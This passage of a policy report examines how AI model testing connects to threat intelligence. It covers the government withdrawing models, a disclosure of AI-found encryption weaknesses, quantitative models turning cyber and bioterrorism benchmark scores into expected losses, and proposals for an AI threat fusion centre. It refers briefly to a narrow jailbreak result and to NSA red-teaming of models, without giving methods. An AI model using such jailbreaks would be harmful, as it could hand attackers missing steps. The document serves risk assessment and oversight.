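A narrow jailbreak can still be serious, so Anthropic's objection doesn't settle the matter. If one of the four answers supplies the step that a hostile state has been unable to complete, the state may not need the other 196. Judging this requires both the test results and intelligence about what adversaries lack. Hersman proposes a standing AI Threat Fusion Center for sharing such information. The government and the company had to invent the rules as they went along, and Hersman blames the confusion on the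 lack of standard procedures and agreed facts.

The order's process did not yet exist during the episode, so we can't tell from it whether the process works. But the episode does show that the government's power over new models goes beyond a voluntary process. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. If this is right, developers have a strong reason to volunteer, but the account is hard to check because VandeHei doesn't name the models or his sources.

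Intelligence officials also gained influence over AI policy more broadly. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, writes that the group is focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

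### How a discovery about encryption reached the public

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI research had exposed weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies' researchers, who had been testing unreleased models, were the first to learn of them. So although the NSA now tests models itself, this finding still had to pass from one organisation to another.

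In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found the weaknesses and promptly reported them to the government. In private conversations that VandeHei dates to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

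The public learned about it in one confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces that week day by day, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds the British part.

| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, unrelated to the secret findings |
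| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | NCSC | The discovery was new and valid, and separate from Anthropic's published research |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had made the discoveries, which did not affect the newer standards |

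The newer standards are for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA wanted organisations to adopt it faster. But two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research that made the company somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of those standards. The NSA did not identify the discoveries it was referring to, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning to Anthropic's research.

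The NSA wanted people to switch quickly from the old encryption to the new standards, but the mistake could have led them to wait by making them think the danger was in the new standards. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, distinguished the two findings the next day, and the companies did so in writing two days after that. The NSA could probably have made the distinction on 2 December without helping an attacker, because Anthropic's research was already public.

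Both American statements that day could be correct. "No immediate threat" describes what adversaries can do now, while the call to hurry reflects how long it takes to replace encryption. Suppose an embassy needs three years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten. A foreign state can record the messages today and store them until it can read them. The last message under the old encryption will be sent three years from now and must stay secret for ten more, so that encryption has to remain unbroken for 13 years. If the embassy can make the change in one year, the old encryption has to last only 11. Equipment creates a similar delay, because a system bought today may use the same encryption for years.

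Whitehouse also supplied part of a threat assessment. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he placed in "the domain of national security", and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. That is more useful to the public than a description of the mathematics would be. But it is a judgement about who currently has the skill and computing power, so it could go out of date as quickly as the NCSC's earlier view that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI.

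### How many confirmations were there?

By 5 December a reader could have counted half a dozen apparently separate confirmations. Besides the bodies in the table, eight technology companies had backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades. The British prime minister's office had agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Most of this agreement seems to come from the same reports by a few developers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it.

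This resembles the circular reporting before the Iraq war, except that a mathematician who receives the details of a weakness can work through them, whereas a foreign intelligence service could not check Curveball's story by rereading it. Outsiders don't know whether the Americans sent the mathematics or only their conclusion. The NCSC's word "valid" is separate evidence if British experts received the mathematics and tested it, but it largely repeats the American conclusion if that was all they received.

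The developers' own findings may be the strongest corroboration, since two companies reached them separately. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and two teams that have read the same research are not fully independent. If they did find the same weaknesses, that is also evidence about the threat, because a third laboratory, possibly in a hostile state, might soon find what two found within months of each other. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

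The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so it isn't possible to calculate how long the finding took to reach the public. If VandeHei's account is right, it took months. Some of that delay was deliberate, and it gave the government time to prepare advice. But it also left companies buying equipment in the autumn unaware of a reason to choose the newer encryption.

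Anthropic and OpenAI, which know most about the weaknesses, are moving fastest, and have brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The federal government's deadline is 2030. The NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and insists that the target is not optional. The companies may be hurrying because they know how serious the weaknesses are, or because young companies have fewer old systems to replace. A hospital manager choosing between 2027 and 2030 can't tell which reason is right, and even cyber security experts had trouble judging the danger that week. Investors had no better information, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

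### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, in which the people who best understand how to test advanced AI often lack the power to act on the results, which belongs to agencies that often lack the skill to test. In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls the registration of generative AI services and requires security assessments, while much of the expertise in severe risks is in research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The China AI Safety and Development Association links several of these institutes but does not test models itself. In the United States, the testers work at the civilian centre, while the White House, the Commerce Department's export control officials and the security agencies hold the power to act.

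The description fits the June withdrawal, when the government acted without facts that both sides accepted, but it fits the NSA less well. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of attacking the best models to find their weaknesses, which contradicts the Asia Society's view that the civilian centre has the most expertise. The two may have different skills in mind. The NSA employs many of the government's best codebreakers, while the centre has more experience working inside AI companies and interpreting general tests. The executive order narrows the gap for computer attacks by giving the NSA more access to models, but it gives the civilian testers no new authority.

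Closing the gap completely might also make companies less candid, since they may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. Hersman found that trust between the government and AI developers was low after the June withdrawal. But according to VandeHei, Anthropic was telling the NSA about its progress on encryption that same summer. This suggests that a body with power over companies can still get candid reports from them, although Anthropic had just lost two models for more than two weeks and had good reason to cooperate.

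## Can a model connect AI test scores to expected harm?

Analysts usually judge for themselves how much harm a test score implies, and report the answer in words. Several research groups have tried to replace this with an explicit calculation that converts a test result into a figure such as losses per year.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize AI companies for using capability thresholds to manage risk without measuring it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, they argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, "not the output". A company that knows only the score can't tell how far its safeguards reduce the expected harm, or whether they are enough.

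### Six steps from a score to a loss

The most detailed method comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They get from a test score to this figure in six steps.

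1. *Choose scenarios.* They combine types of attacker, target and method. Their lists for cyber attacks gave 560 combinations, so they dropped the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured common attacks in which AI was likely to help.
2. *Split each scenario into factors.* They divide the chance of success further, into the steps an attacker has to complete.
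3. *Set a baseline without AI.* They estimate each factor from incident reports and past rates of attack, and an expert reviews the result.
4. *Tie each factor to a benchmark.* A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard.
5. *Ask experts how much AI would help.* For each of the five tasks, experts estimate what the factor would be if that were the hardest task a model could reliably solve.
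6. *Simulate the whole.* A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

The fifth step involves most of the judgement. Experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing a certain kind of malicious software if it had full access to a model that could solve a given coding task more than nine times in ten. They answer for models that don't exist yet as well as for current ones, so when a new model arrives, a threat analyst can use its score to look up the estimated risk the same day. This would remove much of the lag between a test and an assessment.

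The experts answer using a version of the *Delphi method*, a way of combining opinions. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the differences, and each expert revises their estimate privately. For every question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each question easier to answer, but it also creates more chances to combine answers that assume different attacks. One expert may be imagining an attack through a stolen password and another an attack through a software flaw. If the researchers multiply the first expert's answer for one step by the second expert's answer for the next, the product may not describe any attack that could happen.

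The researchers also tested whether their reviewer, a cyber security expert, was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to him. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but the test involved only one person and can't show that he would have noticed small ones.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from level 1 (amateur hackers) to level 5 (the most capable states). The last column of the table compares estimated losses with and without the best AI of late 2025.

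| Level | Scenario | Change in expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing (deceptive messages) | Largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Rise |
| 2 | Selling stolen logins | Rise |
| 3 | Flooding a website to shut it down | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rise |
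| 5 | Espionage | Fall |

The study used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimated losses were considerably higher still for a hypothetical model that could reliably do every task in both. The estimates rose because AI increased the number of attackers in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage in others.

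Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The researchers invited 43 cyber security experts, and nine accepted. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers got estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by telling it to play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all its figures for implausible ones.

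The researchers compared the AI's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario, where they had both. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

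The human experts also disagreed widely about quantities, and more so for harder tasks. Their average for total risk was above the 75th percentile of their distribution because a few very high possibilities pulled it up. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure one-third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The five experts the AI invented agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, but all five came from the same model, much as some of the supposed corroboration about Iraq's weapons came from a single source. The 55% on Cybench was also the model's own score.

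Two of the results suggest how such a model can go wrong. The first is that estimated losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The AI estimator reasoned that current tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But it also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, and that alone lowers the average. Suppose an attack usually costs £1 million but has a 5% chance of costing £100 million. The average is about £6 million. An estimator who gives a range of £0.5 million to £1.5 million leaves out the rare £100 million attack and so understates the expected harm by five-sixths.

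The other is the rise in phishing, which was the largest of all. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write deceptive messages. The estimate may well be right, since AI writes good emails, but it is based mostly on what the estimator already believed about AI rather than on the test scores.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present the results as a starting point for argument. The figures are also old. For attacks on large infrastructure sites, for example, the AI estimator assumed that then-current models could not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins, but within months AISI had results suggesting otherwise.

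### A small example

In a hypothetical case, a testing institute reports the hardest hacking task a new model can reliably solve. A panel has already estimated how a model at that level would affect ransomware attacks on a country's small firms. The last column gives the range the panel is 90% sure contains the true value.

| Factor | Without AI | With the new model | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
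| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 20 to 45 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 40 to 160 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% | 4% to 9% |
| Damage per success | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 to £400,000 |

Without AI, the expected loss is 20 × 50 × 0.04 × £200,000, or £8 million a year. The best guesses for the new model give

30 × 80 × 0.06 × £200,000 = £28.8 million

Multiplying all the lowest values gives £3.2 million, and multiplying all the highest gives £259 million. This range is too wide if the factors are independent, for the same reason that stacked cautious estimates come out too high. To find the right one, treat each factor as lognormal. The ranges extend above and below the best guesses by factors of 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 2, and the logarithms of these factors combine by squares:

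√(0.405² + 0.693² + 0.405² + 0.693²) = 1.136

The 90% range for the total therefore extends a factor of e^1.136, or 3.1, either side of the best guess, from £9 million to £90 million. The average is about £37 million, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above it than below. The new model thus adds about £29 million a year to the expected loss.

Officials can also use the calculation to see which uncertainties matter most. The number of attempts and the damage per attack account for three-quarters of the spread (measured by the squares in the sum above). A better test of the model would do little to reduce the uncertainty in those two, and police records and insurance claims would reduce it more.

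Doubt about the test itself can go into the same calculation. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that they failed to bring out the model's full ability, and that it really belongs one level up, where the average loss would be £150 million. The expected loss is then

0.9 × £37 million + 0.1 × £150 million = £48 million

Including the testers' doubt in the final figure would let an official who reads only that figure take it into account. Murray and colleagues have not yet done this, but they expect the doubt would outweigh every other uncertainty because it would affect all the scenarios at once.

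### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities goes wrong when the steps share a cause. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker completes each step 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so simple multiplication gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

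or 41%, because the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones.

A *Bayesian network* represents such connections in a diagram. Each uncertain factor, such as the attacker's skill, is a point with arrows to whatever it influences, and has a table of probabilities that depend on the points leading to it. Murray and colleagues use a simplified network, and ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In this example, an expert should answer 82% for the second step, and 0.5 × 0.82 is again 41%. But their network has no arrow between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

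A full network can also infer causes from outcomes. If investigators learn that both steps succeeded, the chance that the attacker was skilled rises from 50% to 99%. Similarly, a jump in successful attacks would raise the probability that criminals had obtained a better AI model. Threat analysts could then send evidence to testers as well as receive it from them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use such networks to decide when the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyber attacks. Many depended only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had little evidence to support them. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" without giving a figure. Magic, a smaller company, was more exact. One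 of its conditions is that a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold.

Jackson and colleagues propose a network that would combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as the results of experts' attempts to misuse a model. Officials would update it as new evidence arrived. As a case study, they broke phishing down into measurable parts, including how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose their victims, how many messages they send and what defenders do about it. They don't propose a particular threshold, because how much harm to tolerate is a political question.

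### From a biology test to an epidemic

Biological attacks are harder to model than ransomware because they have been very rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model has six factors.

- How many people have a given level of scientific training
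- What share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- What share the authorities would catch or stop
- What share would try in a given year
- How likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- How many people the epidemic would kill

He then asked what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. In the second, a panel of experts judges that AI can help produce a satisfactory plan of attack. The table gives his estimates and the median answers of eleven reviewers, with 90% ranges in brackets. Six of the reviewers were subject experts and five were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

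| | Chance of an epidemic per year, before | Chance per year, after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

He estimates that the number of people able to make the virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because he assumes that the people newly able to make it are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

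Righetti's central estimates would move the risk from a 2 to a 3 on the two-year scale that the UK's risk register uses for malicious risks. His range for the second case runs from a 2 to a 4, so the model supports an increase much better than it supports a score of 3.

Righetti estimates 2,000 annual deaths before and 14,000 after, and describes the difference as 12,000 additional expected deaths. But both estimates are medians, and for ranges this wide the average is much higher. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths in the second case. A decision based on expected harm should use the average. Readers can spot this problem because he published the ranges along with the totals. He also put the model online so people can try their own assumptions.

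### What the forecasters got wrong

A quicker way to connect a score to a risk is to ask experts directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, with or without help from AI. (LLM stands for large language model.)

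The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers had the virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

The error of more than five years is serious for any threat assessment that depends on capability forecasts. The testing was also slow. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the test, publicly available models had overtaken the experts many months before the evaluation could confirm it.

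A later survey gives reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks like those needed to rebuild a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results.

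| Novices who complete all three main tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| With the internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

Experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on the written test, but they expected too much of it in the laboratory. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with AI, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report of the trial, estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones may help more.

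Before they learned the results, these 77 people also gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. AI had already matched the virologists when they answered, so if that achievement raised the risk fivefold, their answer should have been nearer 1.5%. The panels were different, and the second definition was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Even so, the comparison suggests that experts overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds. Every method that asks people what they would think if a model reached a certain score has this weakness.

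After seeing the trial's results, the median forecast among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it, and the median forecast was 0.7%. By these forecasts, a fivefold increase in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

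Safeguards changed the estimated risk about as much as capability did. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An analyst given only the capability finding would therefore have a figure about three times too high for a country with these safeguards.

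The estimates agree that AI could multiply the annual risk several times from a baseline of a few tenths of a percent. But they aren't fully independent, because Righetti co-wrote the first forecasting study and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of his reviewers.

### Is a number better than a sentence?

These models depend on very few people. Experts who understand both AI and cyber attacks are rare, and those who understand both AI and biological weapons are probably rarer. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. The nine out of 43 who volunteered may also differ from those who declined, for example by being more worried about AI.

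The baselines are also weak, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet. If the baseline is wrong by a constant factor, the multiplier is still correct, because a model that triples losses does so whether they began at £8 million or £16 million. But a minister deciding how much to spend needs the amount in pounds. For biological attacks, there is hardly any record from which to estimate a baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of the subject were often speculative or used limited methods, and concluded that more rigorous work was needed on the whole path from an AI model to an attack. Newer models have made the paper's judgement of what AI could do out of date, but they don't fill the gaps in the evidence about attackers.

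Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. In May 2024 the AI model GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, and by late 2025 the best score was 55%. Once a model can solve every task, its score no longer distinguishes it from a much better model, and the experts' table has no row for either. AISI ran into the same problem in 2026, when its longest tasks became too easy. When this happens, the experts have to start again with a harder benchmark, so a method meant to remove lag can bring it back every year or two.

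Some omissions make the cyber figures too high. The nine models assume attackers can use an AI system that has no safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues justify the second assumption by saying attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for the first few months, but the figures are for annual losses, and defenders now use AI to find and repair flaws.

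Defenders of the models reply that a written judgement makes the same assumptions without stating them. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, for example, argues that if the skills of a few hundred top virologists became available to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release would grow "by orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. Righetti's figure was sevenfold. The difference must come from how many people could use the skills or how many would want to, but the article gives no numbers for either, so a reader can't tell which.

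The reply works well against people who say that we know too little to calculate, because officials have to decide how much to spend on screening DNA orders anyway, and their decision implies some view of the risk. It works less well against the charge of false precision. Righetti's 0.15% comes with a range whose top is seventy times its bottom, and a busy reader will remember the 0.15%. "Unlikely, with low confidence" at least sounds like an opinion. People who repeat a forecast tend to leave out how reliable it is, and stating the forecast as a number does not prevent this.

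If the testers, the intelligence agencies and the ministries all used a model built on the same table of expert estimates, one bad assumption could also mislead them all, as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did. Two teams could reduce this danger by building separate models of the same scenario and comparing them factor by factor. The comparison between human and AI estimators was a small version of this, and most of the disagreement was about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

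The better argument for the models is that events can prove them wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts that when AI can do every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks in which it both locks and steals a victim's files. The increase should be large enough for security companies to see. If it doesn't appear, the researchers will know which estimates to re-examine, whereas almost any outcome would be consistent with a warning that AI will "significantly" increase attacks. Testing the prediction will still be difficult, because AI models and criminals' habits are both changing quickly, and an increase could have other causes.

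## Should the two functions be merged, linked or kept apart?

Governments have tried three designs. The first merges the two functions in one body, where people who measure abilities and people who judge intentions produce a single assessment. The second links separate bodies by formally requiring one to deliver a finding before the other may act. The third keeps the bodies apart and has each report independently.

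| Design | Main example | Errors it reduces | Errors it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Counterterrorism centres | All three, among the centre's own staff | Lost nuance between the centre and everyone outside it |
| Linked | American purchases of drugs against biological attack | Double-counting of evidence | Lag, and lost nuance if the finding is only a yes or no |
| Apart | Rival intelligence agencies | None of the three, but it helps to expose mistakes that a single body would share | All three |

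### Counterterrorism centres

According to *National Counterterrorism Center*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, those agencies sent the White House separate reports on terrorism before 2003, and its staff had to combine them and draw their own conclusions. The government then set up a joint centre to do this work. In August 2004, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, it absorbed that centre into a larger one, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC).

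While Congress was debating whether to put the NCTC into law, Masse (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center*, asked whether centralisation was the right remedy for the failures of 2001. Centralisation helps when each agency holds information the others cannot see, but much less when all the information is already accessible and nobody puts it together.

That happened on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and the agencies had other signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack. A White House review found that counterterrorism staff had failed to combine information the government already held. According to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), the former leaders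 of the 9/11 Commission agreed, testifying that the failure was in analysis, not information sharing.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2010) identified fourteen points of failure before the Christmas bomb attempt. Congress had made the NCTC the government's main body for analysing terrorism, but the committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. The NCTC did not do the further research that might have put Abdulmutallab on a watch list, according to Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010). The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2011) describes the same mistake among analysts inside and outside the centre, who concentrated on threats to American interests in Yemen and paid less attention to threats at home.

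Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in 2003 at the headquarters of the security service, MI5. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. They consider capability and intent together and set the national threat level for international terrorism without needing ministers' approval.

In May 2005, JTAC lowered the threat level after judging that no group currently had both the intent and the capability to attack the UK. On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found the decision reasonable on the intelligence available and unlikely to have affected the chance of preventing the attack. Because JTAC assessed intent and capability together, no caveat could have been lost in a handoff between separate bodies, but it had no intelligence about the plot.

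These two cases probably make the centres look worse than they are, because failures lead to public inquiries while many of the attacks the centres help prevent stay secret. The cases show that merging cannot supply missing evidence or make analysts follow up the evidence they have, but they don't show that separate agencies would have done better.

### What a centre takes from other offices

Creating a centre can take experts away from other offices. Kerr and colleagues found that American intelligence agencies repeatedly staffed new single-issue centres with specialists from regional offices, which seldom got them back. The regional offices then had fewer people who could explain how an issue fitted into a country's politics. Budget cuts after the Cold War made each loss more serious.

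One of these centres, which covered weapons intelligence and arms control, belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence. Around the time of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, it published a detailed list of what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's weapons. Kerr and colleagues noted that the list presented each gap as a missing detail of an active programme, and that nobody took the gaps as a reason to doubt the programme existed.

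Bringing weapons specialists together in the centre therefore helped to separate them from the analysts who studied Iraq as a whole. A centre for AI threats could have the same effect if it took the few intelligence analysts who understand AI away from the offices that study China or organised crime. Its analysts might gain a better understanding of the models but lose some understanding of who is likely to use them.

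### Net assessment in a dozen people

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, merged the two functions on a much smaller scale. In net assessment, analysts compare the strengths, weaknesses and habits of both sides and try to work out how each will respond to the other. The office looked 20 or 30 years ahead. Krepinevich, a former member of its staff, puts its size at about a dozen people and its research budget at roughly $20 million a year. It bought much of its research from outside, so it took few experts from other offices.

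Krepinevich uses the B-1 bomber as an example of the office's work. An engineer might ask whether the bomber could get past Soviet defences, and an intelligence analyst might ask what the Soviet Union intended. The office compared the bomber's cost to the United States with what the Soviet Union would probably spend in response. Suppose a bomber fleet costs $20 billion and leads an anxious opponent to spend $50 billion on purely defensive radars and missiles. The fleet may then be worth buying even if it would do poorly in a war. That conclusion requires both a capability forecast and a judgement about the opponent's fears.

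The office's influence was fragile. According to The New York Times (2025), it depended on the director's relationship with the defense secretary, and some of the office's secret studies went to only one or two readers. The office often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and its work sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), by a former contractor, says that the office had come to produce plenty of analysis but little net assessment.

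On 13 March 2025, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to close. In his memo he reassigned the staff and cancelled the contracts, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he also asked to receive, within 30 days, a plan for rebuilding the office to suit his priorities. The Independent quoted senators for and against the closure. Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower status.

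A small office can combine the two kinds of judgement without much bureaucracy, but it is also easy to close. A long horizon makes closing it even easier, because nobody can show in 2025 that an office forecasting the balance of power in 2050 deserves its budget. An office that looked two years ahead at AI would have a track record to justify its budget much sooner.

### The proposal for an AI Threat Fusion Center

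Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a standing centre where intelligence analysts and AI companies would share classified information. The companies know what their models can do and see what users ask for, while the agencies know which foreign groups are trying to build weapons. In her plan, the centre would:

- combine test results and secret intelligence into assessments of particular threats
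- run classified tests of the most advanced models
- give companies one channel for reporting signs of dangerous use
- judge whether releasing certain scientific data would help attackers
- pass on warnings in a crisis

She would start with biological threats, because companies already have ways to share information about cyber attacks, which are common, but not about biological misuse. Her centre is harder to justify for biological threats, though, because attacks are rare and the agencies may have little intelligence to contribute. Most of the new evidence would then have to come from the companies.

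Suppose someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus splits their questions among three companies' models. Assume that one user in 10,000 has such a plan, and that each set of questions is five times as likely to come from such a user as from an innocent one. A company that sees only its own set should put the chance of a plot at about 0.05%. If the sets are independent evidence, a centre that sees all three can multiply the odds by 125 (5 × 5 × 5), which raises the chance to about 1.2%. That is far from proof, but it may justify a closer look.

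The centre can do this only if it knows that the three accounts belong to the same person. Hersman would let companies share suspicious patterns of behaviour but not user logs that identify people. Her other arrangements involve similar trade-offs.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiable user logs | Protects customers' privacy | The centre may not notice one person using several companies' models |
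| No use of shared threat data to punish companies | Encourages companies to be frank | Regulators may be unable to act on a serious failure that the centre discovers |
| Less secret summaries for people without full clearance | Lets more people use the findings | Caveats may disappear along with the secrets |
| Joint governance by companies and government | Makes information flow both ways | Companies help to run a body that assesses their own products |

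Of these, the summaries matter most to the problem of lost nuance. Only American citizens could get clearances, and Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small, so most of the engineers who decide how to protect a model would see only a summary. The centre would remove the handoff between tester and analyst but create a new one between its own staff and the rest of each company.

The law is another obstacle. Export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone make a weapon, so a company that reports a dangerous finding risks penalties and may be safer staying silent. Competition law can also make rival companies wary of pooling information. Hersman thinks a formal body with clear rules would reduce both problems, though changing the export rules may require an act of Congress. She also expects distrust between the government and the companies, which the forced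 withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June made worse.

Her model for the centre's legal powers and oversight is the NCTC, whose parent organisation, ODNI, is shrinking. In August 2025, ODNI announced a plan to cut its staff by nearly half and move the work of three other centres into its remaining offices. Those centres covered foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biological security. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* described the aim as eliminating redundancy. By 26 July 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, had completed a fourth round of layoffs, according to MeriTalk.

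It is unclear how far the cuts have reached the NCTC. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes reported in June, citing one source, that it had been spared that month's cuts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in July that neither Pulte nor the White House had publicly detailed the latest cuts.

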